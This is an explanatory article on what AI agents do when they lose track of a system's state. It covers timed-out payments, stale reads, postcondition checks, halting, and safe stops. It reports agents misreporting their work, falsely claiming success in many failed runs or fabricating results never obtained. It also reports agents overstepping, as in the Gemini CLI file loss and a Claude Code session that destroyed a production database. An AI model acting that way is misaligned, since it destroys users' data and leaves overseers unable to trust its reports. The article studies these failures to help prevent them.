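# What an AI Agent Should Do After Losing Track of the State of a System

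## What it means to lose track of a system's state

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Agents edit files, change database records, send email, move money and start servers. To take an action, the model writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its inputs, for example a request to charge a card. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result as text. This text is usually the model's only information about what the tool did, and it may not match what actually happened.

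The state of a system is the set of facts about it that determine what the next action will do. For example, whether a folder exists is part of a disk's state, because a command to move files into the folder has a different effect if the folder doesn't exist. An agent's belief about the state is its account of those facts, which it uses to decide how to act, as far as its messages and actions reveal one. The word "belief" here implies nothing about whether the agent has an inner life. An agent has lost track of the state when its belief is wrong, or when the evidence fits several states that call for different actions.

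### A charge that times out

Suppose a company's agent has to charge a customer $1,200, mark the invoice as paid in the customer's record, and email a receipt. It sends the charge to a payment service. Half a minute later the harness returns a timeout, which means only that no answer came back in the time allowed. The customer may pay twice if the agent assumes the charge failed and sends it again, or may get a receipt for a payment that never happened if the agent assumes the charge went through.

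*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a very similar case. It distinguishes a failed call, after which the agent can assume that nothing happened, from an unknown outcome, where the agent cannot tell whether the action took effect, took effect in part, or may still take effect.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes a system built at Xerox's Palo Alto research center that let a program on one machine run a procedure on another almost as if it were local. The caller's machine sends a packet specifying the procedure and its inputs, and the server runs the procedure and sends back the result in a second packet. If the result arrives, the procedure has run exactly once, but if the caller gets an error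 instead, it has run either once or not at all, and "the user is not told which".

A caller that gets no reply from a server can't tell whether the procedure it requested has run. The request may have been lost on the way, or the server may have crashed before acting on it. In both cases the procedure has not run. But the server may also have run the procedure and crashed before replying, or the reply may have been lost. The caller has the same evidence in all four cases, so a more careful error message would not help. An early acknowledgment from the server would show only that the request had arrived.

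Birrell and Nelson did rule out some possibilities. Each call carried an identifier, and the server kept a table of the latest call from each caller, so it could throw away a repeated packet instead of running the procedure twice. Computer scientists call this guarantee "at most once". Under the weaker guarantee of "at least once", a failure reply means that the procedure may have run several times, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington. Birrell and Nelson also set no time limit on a call, so the caller kept waiting for as long as the server's machine answered periodic probes.

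An agent often works without either protection. Its software gives up after a fixed time, even though the request may still take effect later (an in-flight request), and many services treat a repeated request as a new one. That makes the list of possible outcomes longer. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated services with hidden faults and distinguished five outcomes of a write, meaning any request that changes something:

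| Outcome | In the example | What the agent may see |
|---|---|---|
| Never executed | There is no charge and there never will be | A timeout or a server error |
| Executed | The customer has paid $1,200, but the reply got lost | The same timeout or server error |
| Still in flight | There is no charge yet, but one may appear in a minute or in two hours | The same timeout |
| Partly executed | In a batch of charges, only the first half went through | A timeout |
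| Executed twice | The customer has paid $2,400 | A success message |

Li calls two outcomes observation-equivalent if they produce the same response and the same result for every query until the effect of the request becomes visible. For a single charge, a timeout is compatible with the first three rows, and a general server error is no more informative about whether the charge went through. Some errors do show whether a request was executed. When one of Li's services rejected a request because a field had the wrong name, or because too many requests had arrived at once, it had not executed the request. So an agent should not treat the outcome as unknown after every error, and when the outcome is unknown, it should not assume that the request failed.

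A system's state is even harder to track when its actions have physical effects. A Princeton University lecture gives the example of a cash machine that has to dispense $100 and may crash. The machine pays out the money and records the payment in separate steps, so a crash between them leaves its record wrong.

### Other ways for belief and state to come apart

Partial execution can happen within one call, as in the table, or across a whole task. If the charge goes through and the update to the customer's record then fails, the task is half done even though the outcome of each call is clear. Restarting the task will charge the customer twice, and abandoning it will leave a paid invoice marked as unpaid. To finish the task, the agent has to know which steps took effect, and an error message for the whole task may not include that.

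The state can also change without the agent doing anything. A colleague may cancel the invoice after the agent reads the customer's record but before it updates the record. The agent's belief is then out of date, even though no tool has failed and no error has appeared. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a set of 100 test tasks on how agents report failures, includes stale data as one of its five kinds of failure.

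An agent can also mistake a failure for a success. A well-known case, from July 2025, involved Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) follows the account of the user, product manager Anuraag Gupta. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new folder, "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied that it could not rename the folder while working in it, and proposed to create the new folder and then move the files.

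The agent ran `mkdir` to create a folder. According to Gupta, the command failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. It next ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder and the two dots for the folder above. According to the help text for the Windows `move` command, reproduced on CodeProject, a user moving a single file can rename it at the same time. Gupta's explanation is that Windows found no folder called "anuraag_xyz project", so it treated the phrase as a new file name and gave that name to each file in turn, with each file overwriting the previous one until only the last remained.

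Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to reverse what it had done. The agent tried to recover the files from a folder that had never existed. It could not search outside its project folder, which was now empty. In its last message, it wrote "I have failed you completely and catastrophically".

Gupta inferred that the files were overwritten, but this may be wrong. Gupta wrote the analysis with the help of AI and admitted knowing almost nothing about the Windows `move` command. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter objected that `move` with an asterisk and a destination that doesn't exist stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another noted that no file with the expected name had turned up. According to Microsoft's documentation, the command also asks before overwriting a file unless it is running from a batch script, which may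 be how the agent ran it. So it is unclear where the files went.

Whatever the answer, the agent was wrong to risk the user's files without checking that `mkdir` had worked. A backslash at the end of the destination would also have helped, because Windows would then have reported that the path did not exist instead of treating the last part as a file name.

An agent can also mistake a success for a failure. *AI sometimes thinks terminal commands didn't succeed when they did*, a 2025 user post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes an agent that reran commands that had already succeeded, sometimes with duplicate effects.

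### Uncertain agents and confidently wrong ones

Zhu and colleagues give a definition of belief that helps here. They define it as the set of all states that are compatible with the evidence so far. Call this set B. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the new set is

B′ = { f(s, a) : s ∈ B and obs(s, a) = o }

For each state *s* that is still possible, the agent works out what the action would do, f(s, a), and what it would then see, obs(s, a). It keeps the resulting states for which that prediction matches what it did see. Each possible state includes what has happened to any request already sent, which the agent can't see.

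After the timeout in the running example, three possibilities remain: the charge never executed, it executed, or it is still in flight. If the agent looks up the customer's charges and finds one for $1,200 that matches its request, it can rule out "never executed". If it finds none, and the list is up to date, it can rule out "executed" but not "in flight", which is one reason checking can fail.

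An agent that knows it is uncertain considers several states possible, including the true one, whereas a confidently wrong agent has left the true state out. The confidently wrong agent may reason without error from then on and still do damage, because it is reasoning about a system that doesn't exist. It can detect its mistake if it observes something that fits none of the states it considers possible. Zhu and colleagues' planning software reports an error at that point and stops. A language model keeps no explicit list of possible states, so nothing forces it to stop when a result makes no sense.

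Agents are much better at noticing a fault when the tool reports an error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) put faults into the tools of six language models, mostly older or smaller ones. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. The second figure probably overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong, so some of their reports of real faults would have been right by chance.

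Agents can also start out uncertain and end up confidently wrong. Li's agents often saw a timeout, checked for the effect, found nothing and tried again, and then the original request took effect too. In 90% of all episodes in which an agent duplicated an effect, it reported the task as completed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the system's state contradicts.

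### What an agent can do about it

An agent that has noticed the problem has four basic responses:

- **Halt.** The agent stops taking actions that change the system. In the example it sends no second charge, leaves the record alone and holds back the receipt.
- **Check.** It gathers evidence without changing anything. It might look up the customer's charges, or wait and look again.
- **Repair.** It acts to bring the system into the intended state. Sending the charge again is a repair if the first one never executed, and refunding one of two charges is a repair if both did.
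- **Hand off.** It passes the problem to a human who has the authority to resolve it, with an account of what it knows and what it doesn't.

An agent can combine these options, for example by halting while it checks and handing off if the check is inconclusive. Zhu and colleagues add the option of continuing with work that does not depend on the uncertain step. The running example has no such work, since both the record and the receipt depend on the charge, but a longer task might.

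How much an agent can safely try depends on whether it can undo its actions. An action is reversible if a later one can restore the earlier state, as when the agent changes a record from "paid" back to "unpaid". It is compensable if a later action can make up for its effect but cannot restore the earlier state. A refund returns the money, but the customer was still charged and may have been overdrawn in the meantime. Li therefore counted a refunded double charge as a duplicate. An action is irreversible if nothing can undo it or make up for it. Li put sending email in this class. The agent can apologize for a mistaken receipt, but it cannot undo the customer having read it.

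Repairs can go wrong in the same ways as other actions. A refund request may time out, for example, leaving the agent with two unknown outcomes to deal with. Even if a delete command works, the original action may not have been reversible. As Zhu and colleagues point out, deleting the record of a message does not retract a message that has already arrived.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the state. If Gupta's reconstruction is right, the `move` command destroyed files because the folder didn't exist, and would have been easy to reverse if it had. An agent that is wrong about the state may therefore be wrong about which of its actions it can undo.

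## How an agent can notice that it no longer knows the state

An agent has to notice that it has lost track of the state before it can halt, check, repair or hand off. The plainest sign is a missing acknowledgment, as when the charge in the running example times out. An acknowledgment of delivery doesn't show whether the request was carried out. Saltzer, Reed and Clark noted in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) that programs on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had little use for its delivery receipts. The programs needed an answer of "I did it" or "I didn't", which only the receiving program could give.

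A postcondition is something that should be true after an action succeeds. The postcondition of `mkdir`, which the agent in the Gemini CLI case did not check, is that the folder exists. If it doesn't, the command failed, whatever message it returned. A precondition is something that must be true before the action. *StateMirror* (2026) applies preconditions to coding agents by identifying the facts a proposed command relies on, such as the existence of a file, and classing the command as a hallucination if any of them is false. Checking preconditions can reveal a wrong belief before the command does any harm.

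An invariant is a statement that should stay true whatever the agent has just done. In the running example, one invariant is that every invoice marked as paid has exactly one charge. Suppose the agent charges again after the timeout, and its postcondition check passes because it finds one charge. If the first request takes effect an hour later, a nightly test of the invariant will find two charges.

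An agent may also see something that fits none of the states it considered possible. Language models often ignore such surprises. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments where agents worked. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments, they saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating, so these figures probably overstate how often agents missed its significance.

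*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that in 6–26% of runs with a faulty tool, the agent confidently gave a result it had never obtained. This happened when the agent accepted bad data when it first saw it, before any retry, so the best time to check for a fault is right after the action.

### Checking a file move

Suppose an agent has to move 40 files from a folder called `drafts` to one called `archive`. It could check the move like this:

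1. Before the move, the agent lists `drafts` and records the name and size of each file. It also confirms that `archive` exists and has no files with the same names.
2. It runs the move.
3. It lists both folders again. The postcondition is true if `archive` contains all 40 files at their recorded sizes and `drafts` contains none of them.

The checks in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) can return "unknown" as well as true or false, because some systems take a while to show a change. They only read the system's state, so the agent can repeat them safely. They can still be wrong. A check for only the first of the 40 files would pass after a half-finished move. A check that returned false because a slow network drive didn't yet show all 40 might lead the agent to repeat a move that had worked.

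Listing folders takes only an extra tool call or two and some text for the model to read, but a listing doesn't show whether the files' contents are intact. That matters if the files are going to another disk, because the computer has to copy the data. To verify the contents, the agent can compare checksums, which are short codes calculated from all the data in a file that almost certainly differ if the data differ. The computer has to read every file in full before and after the move. At 200 megabytes a second, reading 100 gigabytes takes more than eight minutes each time.

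Saltzer and colleagues recommended this kind of check for transfers between computers, and described a failure that occurred without it. A network at MIT used checksums to test data on each hop between gateways, the machines that joined its parts. One gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data within its own memory. The checksums covered only the hops between gateways, so they didn't detect the error, which corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The files' owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

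A check can also miss damage if it covers too little. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tests a check for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After changing an issue, the software makes a fresh request for the issue's title, text, status, labels and assignees. This check would not detect damage to anything else.

Checking whether an action had its intended effect can make an agent's reports more accurate. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared 144 matched pairs of runs with and without these postcondition checks, and found that the checks reduced incorrect final claims by about 28 percentage points. The reduction was about 52 points in the 27 pairs where an action had only partly worked but the response to it overstated what had been done. The checks didn't help one GPT model, because it was already cautious about claiming success.

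### Agents that claim success without checking

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, by Laksh Advani of the University of Colorado, measured how often agents falsely claim to have finished a task. Advani analyzed 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The agent failed in 1,730 runs. It falsely claimed success in 36% of these failures and admitted failure in 44%, and the rest were unclear. The share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. False claims of success occurred in about 6% of all runs.

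On AppWorld, agents reported success in 67% to 89% of the failures in which they recorded a verdict on their own work, though the models there were older. In a typical false success, the agent read a lot of data, changed nothing and reported that it had finished. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. In its reasoning, the Qwen model tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

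Advani also tested whether a second AI model could catch false successes by reading the transcript. Given a random false success and a random real one, the best of five judges rated the false one more suspect 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated transcripts with such language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than ones that admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. But this can't be the whole explanation, because removing the agent's final message only raised the best judge's score from 58% to 64%.

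Telling the judges to verify the agent's work didn't reliably help either. With a checklist for confirming that the required calls had succeeded, the best judge still scored 58%. On AppWorld, Advani reminded judges that if a task requires a change, an agent can't complete it by only reading data. GPT-4o's score rose from 39% to 54%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 37% to 27%.

These instructions went to judges, which could not query the system. For agents, Kraishan found that a prompt asking them to check after each call did not close the gap between faults that tools report and faults that they don't. Having the harness run the check is probably safer than relying on the model to remember to check and to choose the right check.

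A simple statistical classifier based on the wording of the transcript did much better than the judges. When each flagged 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the runs the classifier flagged were fine, and it was much less accurate in a domain it had not been trained on.

Newer models make different mistakes. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked agents on tau2-bench to label each message to the customer with the stage the task had reached. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right only 6–12% of the time in the middle of a task, usually because they named a stage before anything had changed. GPT-6 Astra was right every time mid-task, once the researchers removed some stray formatting. After the task was complete, it was right only 48% of the time, and all its errors named an earlier stage. An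 agent that believes a finished task is unfinished may do part of it again.

### Failures that an agent could repair but doesn't notice

Even when an agent writes checks, they may miss the failure. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for five kinds of task, including playing arcade games, adding and removing servers to match demand, and compiling a daily report from AppWorld's apps. Many of the programs checked their own assumptions. The researchers then changed the environment and ran the programs in it with no model watching. A program failed if its score fell below half of the original.

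Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote checks that missed 52% of failures in the game Seaquest, 55% in another game, 64% in the server task and 89% in AppWorld, but caught all eight in the fifth task. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. After a change to the game made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached another one. Rescues fell to zero, but the check raised no alarm because it had nothing to test.

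When Codex was called back without being told what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 failures that had raised no alarm in Seaquest, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in AppWorld. These totals include programs that had no checks. Another experiment tested whether detection or repair was the bottleneck by replaying ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day four. Failing Seaquest programs achieved 35% of their normal value with no repairs, and 46% when their own checks could call Codex. With those checks, a perfect repairer would have added only one percentage point. Replacing the checks with an outside monitor, built from records of normal runs, raised the figure to 81%.

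So Codex's main difficulty was noticing the failure. Two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, also had trouble with repair and mostly failed to fix the server programs even when called. Repair in this study meant rewriting a program, with a chance to try it out first. It did not include recovering lost files or money, which may be impossible however early the agent notices the failure.

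Codex wrote much better checks when its instructions explained that only a failed check would call it back. Its checks then missed 6% of failures in Seaquest, down from 69%, and none in AppWorld, down from 95%. Its Seaquest programs now checked that rescues kept happening. Three open-weight models given the same explanation in AppWorld still missed 84–100% of failures. Simply asking Codex to monitor more things produced Seaquest monitors that missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal episodes.

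### The missing Terraform state file

The record of the system that an agent relies on may be missing or wrong. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course community DataTalks.Club, described such a case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published on the blog alexeyondata in March 2026.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website with Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, databases and networks. The user writes a configuration listing what should exist, and Terraform creates, changes or deletes things to match. It keeps a state file that links each item in the configuration to a real object in the cloud. By default, Terraform looks up the latest details of everything in this file before planning changes, according to *Purpose of Terraform State*, a page by its maker, HashiCorp. Terraform doesn't search the cloud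 for objects that the file leaves out. If the file itself is missing, Terraform has nothing to look up, so it plans to create everything in the configuration.

By default, Terraform keeps the state file in the folder where the user runs it, and Grigorev's was on an old computer. To save $5–10 a month, he had also added the new site to the configuration for his existing course platform, against Claude's advice. Without the state file, Terraform on the new computer planned to build the whole platform again. In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalled stopping the agent because the plan listed a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. But the agent was running without permission prompts and had already created some duplicates.

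Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder over and didn't notice when the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates another way. Grigorev let it go ahead, thinking the file listed only the duplicates, but it listed the live course platform. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

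The cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev has since moved the state file to online storage, set up independent backups and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

A precondition check before the destroy command could have prevented the loss. If the state file had listed only duplicates, everything in it would have been about an hour old, but it listed a database with two and a half years of coursework. Terraform can show what it is about to delete and wait for approval, but this command ran with automatic approval.

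### When the state has changed since the agent read it

An agent's belief about a system can be right when the agent forms it but wrong by the time the agent acts on it. Some commands fail safely when this happens, such as an edit that quotes the text it should replace, which will fail if a colleague has since changed that text. But as *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out, an instruction to insert something after line 12 contains nothing to compare with the file, so it goes ahead even if the text that was on line 12 has moved.

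A common protection for databases is a version check. The database raises a record's version number with every change, and accepts the agent's write only if the number hasn't changed since the agent read the record. This means the database also rejects the write when someone has changed a detail that doesn't affect the agent's action.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this problem with a benchmark called ShiftGuard. It covers 16 operations, such as promoting a snapshot of some data, which is safe only if the snapshot has passed validation. Between the read and the write, the researchers made either a harmful change, such as marking the validation as failed, or a harmless one, such as updating an audit field. They then compared several guards on the write:

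| Guard | Blocks the write if | Harmless changes blocked | Writes safely completed, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global check | Anything the system tracks has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | The record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition check | The conditions for a safe write no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

In the main test, 45.5% of writes were unsafe with no guard, and all three guards prevented every unsafe write. An agent that halts whenever anything changes will therefore avoid harm but abandon a lot of safe work. The amount depends on how many changes are harmless in practice, which ShiftGuard doesn't measure because its test used a preset mix of changes.

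The condition check can catch only the dangers covered by its list of conditions. In tests of five kinds of unlisted danger, such as an expired approval, it let every write through, while the version check stopped three of the five kinds. If the conditions are uncertain and a mistake would be serious, some needless blocks may be worth accepting.

The database also has to do the check and the write in one step. When the software checked first and wrote afterwards, and the researchers made their change in between, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. This was a worst case, and when changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe. The version number should come from the software's own record of the read. When the guard used the number the model supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote down a wrong number that happened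 to match the new version.

A guard that blocks a write also has to give the agent the reason. One study tested four small models on harmful changes, where retrying was never safe. The models retried after 48.2% of blocks when the message reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried after 1.6% of blocks when the message identified the failed condition and gave the current value.

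## Halting, and when a stop leaves things safe

The argument for halting as soon as an agent loses track of the state has three premises:

1. The agent's further actions would rest on a belief that is false, or may be.
2. Each of those actions may add damage.
3. Stopping adds none.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that illustrates the first two. An agent using GPT-5 had to build a website in a repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks. At its second step, the agent ran a command to enter the repository. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. The agent then wrote every page in the wrong folder, and no error appeared until step 23, when Git reported that the agent was not in a repository. Misplacing a few web pages does little harm, but the Gemini CLI agent made the same kind of mistake before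 moving a user's files, and the files vanished.

The first premise doesn't apply to work unrelated to the uncertain step, and the agent can continue that work. The third premise is more doubtful. Engineers have built some systems in which it is nearly true, and these show what a safe stop requires.

### Fail-stop and fail-fast

In *Fail-Stop Processors*, Schlichting and Schneider (1983) define a fail-stop processor as one that automatically halts whenever something inside it fails, before the effects are visible outside it. A processor that writes a wrong result and then halts is therefore not fail-stop.

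A year later, Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* split the definition into three properties. The processor halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see. Any other processor can detect that it has halted. Part of its storage survives every failure, and the others can still read it, so one of them can take over its work. An agent that just goes quiet may lack the last two properties. People may not notice for hours that it has stopped, and if its plan existed only in the text the model was working from, a colleague may not be able to take over.

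Schneider says that real processors have none of these properties and that most don't even approximate them well. Schneider's design for a better approximation uses voting. To survive one fault, two processors run the same program and three others each keep a copy of its storage. The storage processors accept a write only if both program processors request it, and they halt the pair if the requests differ. Two faults at once can still defeat this arrangement, and no finite amount of hardware can rule out every combination of faults.

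The design also assumes that processors fail independently. Two copies of a language model that read the same misleading tool result may well make the same mistake, in which case comparing their outputs won't reveal it.

It is also hard to know that something has halted. *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Sabel and Marzullo, 1994) points out that crashes can't be detected reliably in an asynchronous system, where messages can take any amount of time to arrive. A halted processor looks the same as a slow one. Schneider warns of disastrous consequences if some processors conclude that another has halted when it hasn't. A second agent that takes over from one that has only slowed down could charge the customer twice.

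In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) applied the idea to software at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers. Gray calls a module fail-fast if it "either functions properly or stops". A fail-fast program checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and if it finds an error, it signals the failure and stops. Fail-fast is a looser requirement than fail-stop, because even a program that detects errors quickly may do some damage first.

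Gray distinguishes reliability, which means not doing the wrong thing, from availability, which means doing the right thing in time. Stopping protects reliability but reduces availability. In Gray's example of a typical large system, an operator decides within three minutes that the system needs a restart, but getting all the users working again takes 90 minutes. Tandem addressed this by keeping a second copy of each process ready to take over. Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software are transient, so the second copy would usually succeed where the first had failed.

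That would be less likely to work for an agent with a false belief. If a fresh copy of the model receives the same transcript, it starts with the same misleading evidence and perhaps the first copy's wrong conclusion.

### Why PostgreSQL crashes on purpose

The PostgreSQL database deliberately crashes in one situation where it can't determine what has happened to its data. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the new data in memory and copies it to disk later. If the data must survive a power cut, the program calls `fsync`, which is supposed to return success only when the data is on the disk.

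PostgreSQL records each change in a log before it changes its table files, a method called write-ahead logging. It periodically runs a checkpoint, which writes the changes to the table files, calls `fsync` on them and, if this succeeds, discards the part of the log it no longer needs.

After a storage error corrupted a user's database, Ringer (2018), in *PostgreSQL's handling of fsync() errors is unsafe and risks data loss*, explained to the other developers what had gone wrong:

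1. The disk failed to store some of the data, and `fsync` returned an error. PostgreSQL treated the checkpoint as failed and kept the log.
2. PostgreSQL later tried the checkpoint again, which meant calling `fsync` again. Linux had already reported the error once and no longer treated the lost data as waiting for the disk. It had nothing left to write, so it returned success.
3. PostgreSQL completed the checkpoint and moved on, although the data had never reached the disk.

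Ringer proposed that PostgreSQL should crash at the first such error. Another developer, Tom Lane, replied "Surely you jest" and argued that under POSIX, the standard for this kind of operating system, a successful `fsync` covers all earlier writes to the file. Ringer read the standard as not specifying what happens after an error.

Operating systems may drop data they fail to write to disk because keeping it all for another attempt could turn a disk fault into a memory shortage, according to *Postgres, fsync, and OSs (specifically linux)*, a post on the PostgreSQL mailing list. FreeBSD keeps the data and tries again, according to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors*. So a retry that is reasonable on FreeBSD can hide a loss on another system, and the program may receive only a success message in both cases.

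PostgreSQL couldn't repeat the lost write, because `fsync` doesn't identify which data failed. Ringer considered replaying the log for the affected file while the database kept answering other queries, but expected this to be "extremely error-prone and hard to test".

PostgreSQL's developers chose to make the server crash when fsync() fails. Munro (2018) announced the change in *PANIC on fsync() failure*, saying it would "violently prevent any future checkpoint attempts" after the first failure. When the server restarts, it replays the log from the last good checkpoint and writes the data again. The developers also made the change in older supported versions, and MySQL and MongoDB adopted similar ones. Crashing is still the default, according to the *Error Handling* page of PostgreSQL's documentation. An administrator can choose to allow retries, but should first find out what the operating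 system does with data it has failed to write.

When PostgreSQL crashes, it loses what it held in memory about its files, but it can rebuild that from its log. An agent halfway through a batch of charges usually has no such log. Halting would keep it from making things worse, but the agent would still have to find out which customers had paid.

Even with a log, crashing doesn't always leave a system safe. In *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* (2020), Rebello, Patel and colleagues tested the storage programs PostgreSQL, Redis, LMDB, LevelDB and SQLite. They made one disk write fail while each program stored a single item, and imitated how three Linux file systems respond. None of the five handled every case correctly. Redis didn't even check whether `fsync` had succeeded.

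PostgreSQL went wrong in two ways. In some tests, a write to its log failed. PostgreSQL reported that the transaction had failed, then crashed and restarted. The operating system was still running and had the log entry in memory, so PostgreSQL read the entry and carried out the transaction after all. By then, a user who had seen the failure message might have repeated the transaction, as with the timed-out charge.

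In other tests, one setting of the ext4 file system delayed the error until the next call to `fsync`. By then PostgreSQL had completed the checkpoint and discarded the log, so it could lose data that had been safe before the update.

Rebello and colleagues recommend that programs recover from what is actually on the disk. A poster on the mailing list of OpenLDAP, the project behind LMDB, disputes their results for LMDB, arguing that the simulated failure was not a valid test of how LMDB writes. This objection does not address the weakness in PostgreSQL's method, which is that a program can crash and restart without clearing a false record held outside the program.

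### What a stop leaves behind

When an agent stops, the system it was working on keeps running. Suppose the agent in the running example halts after the charge times out. The charge may still go through an hour later. Meanwhile the record shows the invoice as unpaid, so a colleague may ask the customer to pay again, or the system may send an automatic reminder.

A halted agent may also hold a lock on a record, which prevents other programs from changing it until someone releases the lock or it expires. Or the agent may have stopped halfway through a migration, the conversion of a database to a new structure. An application that expects the old structure will fail on the converted records, and one that expects the new structure will fail on the rest. In these cases the third premise is false, and the harm may grow while the agent waits.

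The agent needs to reach a safe state, a condition in which the system can be left alone without further harm. How easily it can do so depends on the system. An unsent draft is always in a safe state, but a half-migrated database that customers are using is not, and an aircraft in flight can't reach one by stopping.

Machine designers have to decide how a machine should reach its safe state. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The last column of the table gives a rough counterpart for agents, which is not part of the standard.

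| Category | What happens to the machine | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power to its moving parts at once | The harness kills the agent in the middle of a task |
| 1 | It uses power to come to a controlled stop, and then loses power | The agent brings its work to a safe point, and the harness then removes its write access |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The agent stops making changes but could start again |

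Cutting power immediately is not always safest. A heavy saw blade may take longer to stop if the power is cut than if the motor brakes it. Similarly, killing an agent can leave in place a lock that it would have released. But a controlled stop takes time and depends on the controls working. The standard allows categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, but not category 2, which leaves the machine able to move. This suggests removing an agent's write access once it has stopped, in case it acts on its false belief again. A human may also order the stop, but whether the agent will comply is a separate question.

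In the running example, a controlled stop might mean adding a note to the invoice that a charge may be outstanding, pausing the automatic reminders and then giving up write access. These steps are sensible whether the charge never executed, executed or is still in flight. Marking the invoice as paid would be right only if the charge executed. An agent that doesn't know the state can therefore take a few more actions to make a stop safe, even though the first premise seems to forbid them, as long as each one is safe in every state that is still possible.

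The agent's list of possible states has to include the true one. An agent that is confident but wrong can leave out the true state without noticing, and then even the action it takes to reach a safe state may do harm.

### The Cruise collision

For automated vehicles, the corresponding term is "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first.

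On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, according to Smart Cities Dive, and stopped. It then pulled over with her pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the car had classified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over instead of making an emergency stop, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Carrier Management (2024) reports that this happened because the car failed to detect where the woman was and misidentified both the point of impact and its own position.

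The car had tracked the pedestrian accurately until the first collision. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software then lost track of her and "in essence" forgot her. Her legs were partly in view of one camera while the car dragged her, but the software didn't detect her.

The pullover was a safety measure, meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition (*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, 2024). Moving out of traffic may be sensible after another vehicle hits the car from the side, but it was dangerous with a person under the car. Staying put would have been safer in both situations because it did not depend on the car correctly identifying what it had hit.

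*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that the car could have prevented the dragging by waiting for a remote worker's confirmation before moving after the crash with the pedestrian. The remote assistance team seems to have known of the dragging almost immediately, although Cruise's crisis team didn't work it out until early the next morning. So people who could interpret the scene were available, but the car moved without their approval.

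Waiting in the road can also cause problems. Since the service began in 2022, San Franciscans had complained that Cruise vehicles got stranded and obstructed emergency vehicles. A rule that a car should always stay where it stops would make these problems more common. The case for waiting is much stronger after a collision with a person, when a wrong move can be catastrophic.

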